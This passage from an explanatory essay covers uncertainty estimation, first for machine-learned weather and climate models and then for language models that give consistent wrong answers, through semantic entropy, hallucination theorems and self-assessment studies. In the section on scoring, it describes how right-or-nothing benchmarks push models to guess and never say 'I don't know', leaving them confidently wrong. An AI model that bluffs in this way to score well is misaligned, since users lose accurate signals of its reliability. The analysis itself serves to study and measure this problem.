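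The network predicts a mean and a variance for the small variables' effect. Over periods comparable to a weather forecast, adding uncertainty in the network's weights to random draws from the predicted variance barely changed the spread. Making the noise change gradually over time had a larger effect. Spread and error then grew at similar rates, whereas independent noise at every step left the spread too small.

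Over longer periods, and when the researchers changed the external forcing (comparable to adding greenhouse gases), well-calibrated forecasts required both kinds of uncertainty. Uncertain weights widened the range of climates the simulations explored, and random noise helped the simulations move from one climate state to another.

The two kinds of uncertainty didn't separate cleanly. Where training examples were scarce, some plausible settings of the weights predicted very large random variation, which also raised the aleatoric estimate. More training data didn't significantly reduce the epistemic estimate, although it was expected to. A slower, more exact method gave a lower epistemic estimate, so some of the estimated uncertainty may have come from the faster method's approximation.

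If the same is true of full-scale models, a good spread-skill ratio for weather is weak evidence about climate. Suppose uncertainty about the weights accounts for 2% of the error variance in a weather forecast. A model that omits this uncertainty would still have a ratio of 0.99. But if the resulting error is the same every day, it could dominate a climate average over thousands of days, as in the power company's forecasts for many households. FGN was also trained on data through 2022 and tested on 2023, so the climate had little time to change before the test.

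## Language models that are consistent and wrong

People who ask a chatbot a question often have only its answers to go on. If they ask several times and always get the same answer, they may take this as evidence that it is right. Uncertainty scores based on this idea catch many errors but miss those that a model repeats every time.

### Measuring variation in meaning

The most direct measure of a language model's spread is the probability it gives to each token. When a question has lettered options, each answer is a single token whose probability can serve as the model's confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models were well calibrated on a wide range of such questions. Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

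Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by measuring variation in meaning instead of wording:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Have a language model judge whether one answer implies another and vice versa, given the question, and put answers that imply each other in the same group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and calculate the entropy of the groups.

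If P(c) is the total probability of the answers with meaning c, semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

When the token probabilities aren't available, the share of the ten answers in each group works about as well. The table uses these shares. The first three rows are for the question "What is the capital of Australia?", and the last row is for "Name a city in France."

| Ten answers | Entropy of the wording | Semantic entropy | Correct answers |
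|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" ten times | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| "Canberra" five times, "It's Canberra" five times | 1 bit | 0 bits | 10 |
| "Sydney" seven times, "Canberra" three times | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 3 |
| Ten different French cities | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 10 |

Semantic entropy correctly counts "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as the same answer, but it gives ten matching wrong answers the same score as ten matching right ones. It is highest for the French cities, where the answers vary because the question has many right answers. Farquhar and colleagues state that they don't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Ten samples can also miss some of the spread. A model that gives a different answer 10% of the time produces ten matching answers 35% of the time.

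Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions and six models. They measured performance by AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. Some of its mistakes came from the grouping step. In one case, it treated a model as uncertain because some answers gave a full date and others only the year.

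The method is meant to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, one model sometimes named the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but incorrect one. Farquhar and colleagues do not count misconceptions learned from the training data or systematic failures of reasoning as confabulations, and they write that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad".

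An average AUROC can hide how poorly semantic entropy detects errors on which all the samples agree. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, who drew fifteen samples per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors where the samples differed but only 0.46 on errors where they all agreed. A score near or below 0.5 is expected in the second case, because a unanimous wrong answer gets the lowest possible entropy and so looks at least as safe as a correct one.

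### How often are confident answers wrong?

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model had answered correctly over repeated attempts. They asked each question again after an irrelevant introduction, such as a message from a child who wanted help with a school project, and some of the model's answers were now wrong.

A wrong answer counted as confident if its confidence was above the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of wrong answers were above it, depending on the model and the measure of confidence. Semantic entropy, one of the three measures, also missed such errors. Models trained to follow instructions did worse. The base version of Mistral, an open model, gave the first token of the answer a probability of at least 0.5 in about 20% of its errors. The instruction-trained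 version gave it a probability of at least 0.9 in about the same share of its errors.

A second introduction, about two students preparing for a test, produced many of the same confident errors. For the instruction-trained Mistral on one dataset, 36% of the confident errors that occurred with either introduction occurred with both, compared with 8% for random selections of its errors. This suggests that the errors are not due to chance alone. A user could discover some of them by rephrasing the question, since the model answers the plain version correctly.

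*HACK* (2025) sorts errors by how certain the model is and by whether its weights contain the right answer. Simhi and colleagues studied only cases where the weights do contain it, in models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They left out any question that a model gets wrong however the question is worded.

In Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), 53 people on a graduate computer science course tested OpenAI models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, and drew 50 answers per question. GPT-4.1 chose the same option at least 80% of the time in 77% of these tests, and its usual answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in only 62% of tests, and its usual answer was wrong in 36% of those. Its overall accuracy was 52%, slightly higher than GPT-4.1's 48%.

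Many of the errors also recurred when different people wrote the prompt. On 28% of the questions, everyone who tested GPT-4.1 found at least 80% agreement among its answers and no more than 30% correct answers, although only two or three people tested a typical question. Part of the agreement probably comes from a preference for certain positions in the list of options. Althoubi reports that when Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%.

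The course data did not include the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions. Both models got 48% right, but GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other 89% of the time on average, compared with 82% for the smaller model. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and was not trained in extended reasoning, so its 48% error rate is a poor guide to newer models. Even asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step reduced the error rate of its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

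### Reasoning leaves fewer but more similar errors

Reasoning models and ordinary ones usually also differ in training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. Models with 8 and 32 billion weights answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, eight times in each mode.

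For each problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the probability that two of them, chosen at random, would match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers, and nₐ is the number that give answer a. If five of the eight answers are wrong, and four of those are "12" and one is "15", then C = (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6.

| Benchmark | Weights | C without reasoning | C with reasoning |
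|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8 billion | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 8 billion | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 billion | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 32 billion | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning than without it in all ten comparisons of benchmark and model size. The same was true on problems where both modes made errors, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them. This counts against one possible explanation, that a reasoning model fails only on the hardest problems, where one wrong answer may be especially likely.

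Reasoning also made errors much less common. On average, the share of problems with fewer than half the answers correct fell from 37% to 14%. Users are therefore better off with reasoning overall, even though repeated sampling is less effective at revealing the errors that remain.

### Facts that appear once

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that, under certain conditions, a well-calibrated model must produce such statements at a minimum rate. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which no general rule can predict. It makes these assumptions:

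- The training documents are independent draws from one unchanging source.
- Every document is true and contains at most one fact.
- The model generates text without a prompt.
- The training data gives no indication of which unseen statements are true.

Let s be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents, n. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, the rate of hallucination is at least

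s − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

F is the number of true facts and H the number of possible false ones, so the third term is usually tiny. The quantity s estimates how often new text would contain a fact missing from the training data. In the earlier example with 1,000 draws from 1,000 equally likely outcomes, about 368 outcomes appear exactly once and about 368 never appear. The share of draws whose outcome appears only once, 36.8%, therefore matches the chance that the next draw will be new. A calibrated model has to produce new facts at roughly this rate. Since it can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, nearly all the new facts it produces are false.

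The theorem does not imply that a model will invent facts that appear many times in its training data, or make mistakes in arithmetic, which follows learnable rules. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model hallucinates with high probability if it gives substantial probability to statements outside its training data, whether or not it is calibrated. Their proof assumes that true statements are rare among all possible statements and that unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

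Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the theory to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". Their first theorem compares generating answers with recognizing valid ones. It uses the model's own probabilities to classify responses as valid or invalid, on a test where half are valid and half are random errors. If e is the share of responses that this classifier gets wrong, the model's rate of generating errors is at least

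2e − V/E − δ

V is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, E is the smallest number of invalid ones, and δ measures miscalibration at one probability threshold. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that its prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use. It applies to any network design.

Their second theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, as with birthdays. The training text gives either this answer or "I don't know". With N training examples and a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

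s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and the model is calibrated, the error rate is at least 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, or 18%. With 1 million examples, the third term is larger, so the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%.

Both theorems apply to base models, which have had only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid hallucinations by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to all others.

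### Why a guess becomes consistent

The theorems explain why models invent facts, but not why they repeat the same invented fact. A calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday would spread its answers over 365 dates, with an entropy of 8.5 bits. Semantic entropy would easily detect this. When Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates.

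Consistent errors have other causes, such as a misconception common in the training text or a task the model is badly suited to. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in all ten attempts when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The task is difficult partly because the model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model, spells the word out and counts correctly.

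Scoring can also make a model repeat one guess when its guesses would otherwise vary. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that, under this rule, declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the right answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way.

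The same rule also discourages variety. Suppose a model assigns calibrated probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% to three possible answers. It will be right 34.5% of the time (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25²) if it samples from these probabilities, but 40% of the time if it always gives the first answer. Training that rewards only right answers therefore favours repeating the first answer, which reduces semantic entropy to zero even though the answer is wrong 60% of the time.

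This fits evidence that further training can damage calibration. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Ding suggests that such training may also explain GPT-4.1's high agreement, but does not test this.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target. For example, a benchmark could instruct the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, with one point for a right answer, minus nine for a wrong one and zero for "I don't know". An answer with a 40% chance of being right would score −5 on average, and one with a 95% chance would score 0.5. A model therefore scores better by declining to answer when its confidence is low. This wouldn't stop a model from confidently repeating a misconception, although training with this penalty would count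 the error more heavily against it.

### Looking for missing knowledge

Some methods are designed to detect whether a language model's uncertainty comes from ignorance. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", almost every writer would continue with the same word, so a model's uncertainty about that word is mostly epistemic. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tested two ways to tell such cases apart.

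The first method puts a possible answer in the prompt and measures how much it influences the model:

1. Take the model's most likely next tokens for a text.
2. For each one, make a new prompt with the text and that token, followed by a marker for a new document and the original text again.
3. Measure the entropy of the model's next prediction, and keep the lowest value across the new prompts.

If the model lacks a fact, it should tend to copy the suggested token, so the entropy should fall, but if many continuations are reasonable, one suggestion should make little difference. Training on pairs of answers relies on the same idea, but this method does not require retraining the model.

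In an artificial task, a small network learned to copy a suggested answer, even a wrong one, only when the question had a fixed answer. The results on real text were weaker. Ahdritz and colleagues had no true probabilities to compare with, so they used a larger model as a substitute and tested whether the method could predict when that model would be confident. The AUROC was 0.68–0.71 for a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, 0.61 for one with 30 billion, and 0.53–0.54, close to chance, for the Pythia models.

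Their second method worked much better. They trained a linear classifier to predict the larger model's confidence from the smaller model's internal activations. For LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion weights, the AUROC was 0.93 on new Wikipedia articles and 0.79 on computer code, which the classifier had not seen in training. These figures leave out intermediate cases. Including them lowered the classifier's accuracy on Wikipedia from about 85% to about 75%.

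These tests covered tokens on which the smaller model was uncertain, typically with an entropy of 2 to 4 bits, so they don't show whether either method can detect a confident error. The larger model is also an imperfect substitute for the truth. If it confidently repeats a misconception, the classifier learns to treat that misconception as knowledge.

### Asking a second model

A second model can sometimes reveal an error that the first one repeats every time. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes running the first model's answer through a second model and treating a low probability for the answer's tokens as a warning. The method doesn't require known correct answers, and it can flag a response even when the first model gave it a probability close to 1.

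Comparing two models' answers can't reveal an error that both models make. In a small exploratory test, Ding compared the GPT models' answers with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than chance would predict. Models from different companies probably learn from much of the same text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

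### Tracing uncertainty through written reasoning

It is expensive to train several large language models, so *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* estimates epistemic uncertainty from one. The method measures how much the probability p of a token would change if each weight changed slightly, then adds up the squares of these sensitivities:

Var(p) ≈ ‖∇_θ p‖²

This is a version of the Laplace approximation, simplified by treating all the weights as independent and equally uncertain. The researchers calculated it at every step of a model's written reasoning, for the next token and for the final answer. They also calculated two measures of aleatoric uncertainty and trained a classifier on all of these to predict whether the final answer was correct.

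The AUROC on school mathematics problems was between 0.73 and 0.81 for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.80 in the best case. The AUROC on logic puzzles varied more, from about 0.52, barely better than chance, to 0.80.

Incorrect reasoning usually had higher uncertainty, but the estimated epistemic uncertainty about the final answer was lower when that answer was wrong. A user who trusted answers with low epistemic uncertainty could therefore have favoured the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the models were moving towards wrong answers that had strong support in the training data.

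The formula also tends to give very low estimates for near-certain answers, even when they are wrong. For a yes-or-no answer with probability p, the sensitivity of p to the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), so its square is about 640 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5 if nothing else changes.

### Can a model report its own reliability?

A more serious objection to relying on samples is that a model's weights may contain information about its reliability that repeated answers don't show. In Simhi and colleagues' experiment, the weights contained the right answer even when the model confidently gave a wrong one.

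Kadavath and colleagues tested two ways to extract such information. In the first, a model generates an answer and then the probability that it is true. Without examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and often close to 50%. Adding graded examples mainly improved calibration, and had less effect on how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. Some of the ability to recognize errors must therefore come from the model's earlier training.

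In the second, they trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the fraction that were correct as the target. The table gives the AUROC after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks listed.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
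| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The model's predictions of success carried over well from trivia to arithmetic but poorly to several other tasks. They were also often poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. On the last-word task, the model trained on trivia predicted a low chance of success for nearly every question.

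The predictions did change sensibly with new information. For a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the predicted chance of a correct answer rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

A question's general difficulty could explain much of this success. To test whether the predictions also reflected knowledge specific to each model, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text. The first model's average predicted chance of answering correctly was 46% on questions that only it answered correctly and 41% on questions that only the second model answered correctly. The second model's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on the first model's. The predictions therefore contained some information about the particular model, but the differences were small.

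These results are compatible with the argument about samples, because training on graded answers adds outside evidence, as with the error predictors described earlier. This evidence covers only the kinds of question that someone has graded. Farquhar and colleagues tested a simpler predictor of this type that used a model's internal activations. Its average AUROC was 0.687, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy, and its performance dropped when the new questions came from a different dataset.

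Newer models have the same difficulty. Althoubi combined six confidence signals using answers to mathematics problems, but the combination brought no improvement on the other four benchmarks. A signal's meaning could even reverse while the weights stayed the same. In the Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, a high answer probability suggested a correct answer when reasoning was off but a wrong answer when it was on. A user would need some questions with known answers to find out how to interpret the signal.
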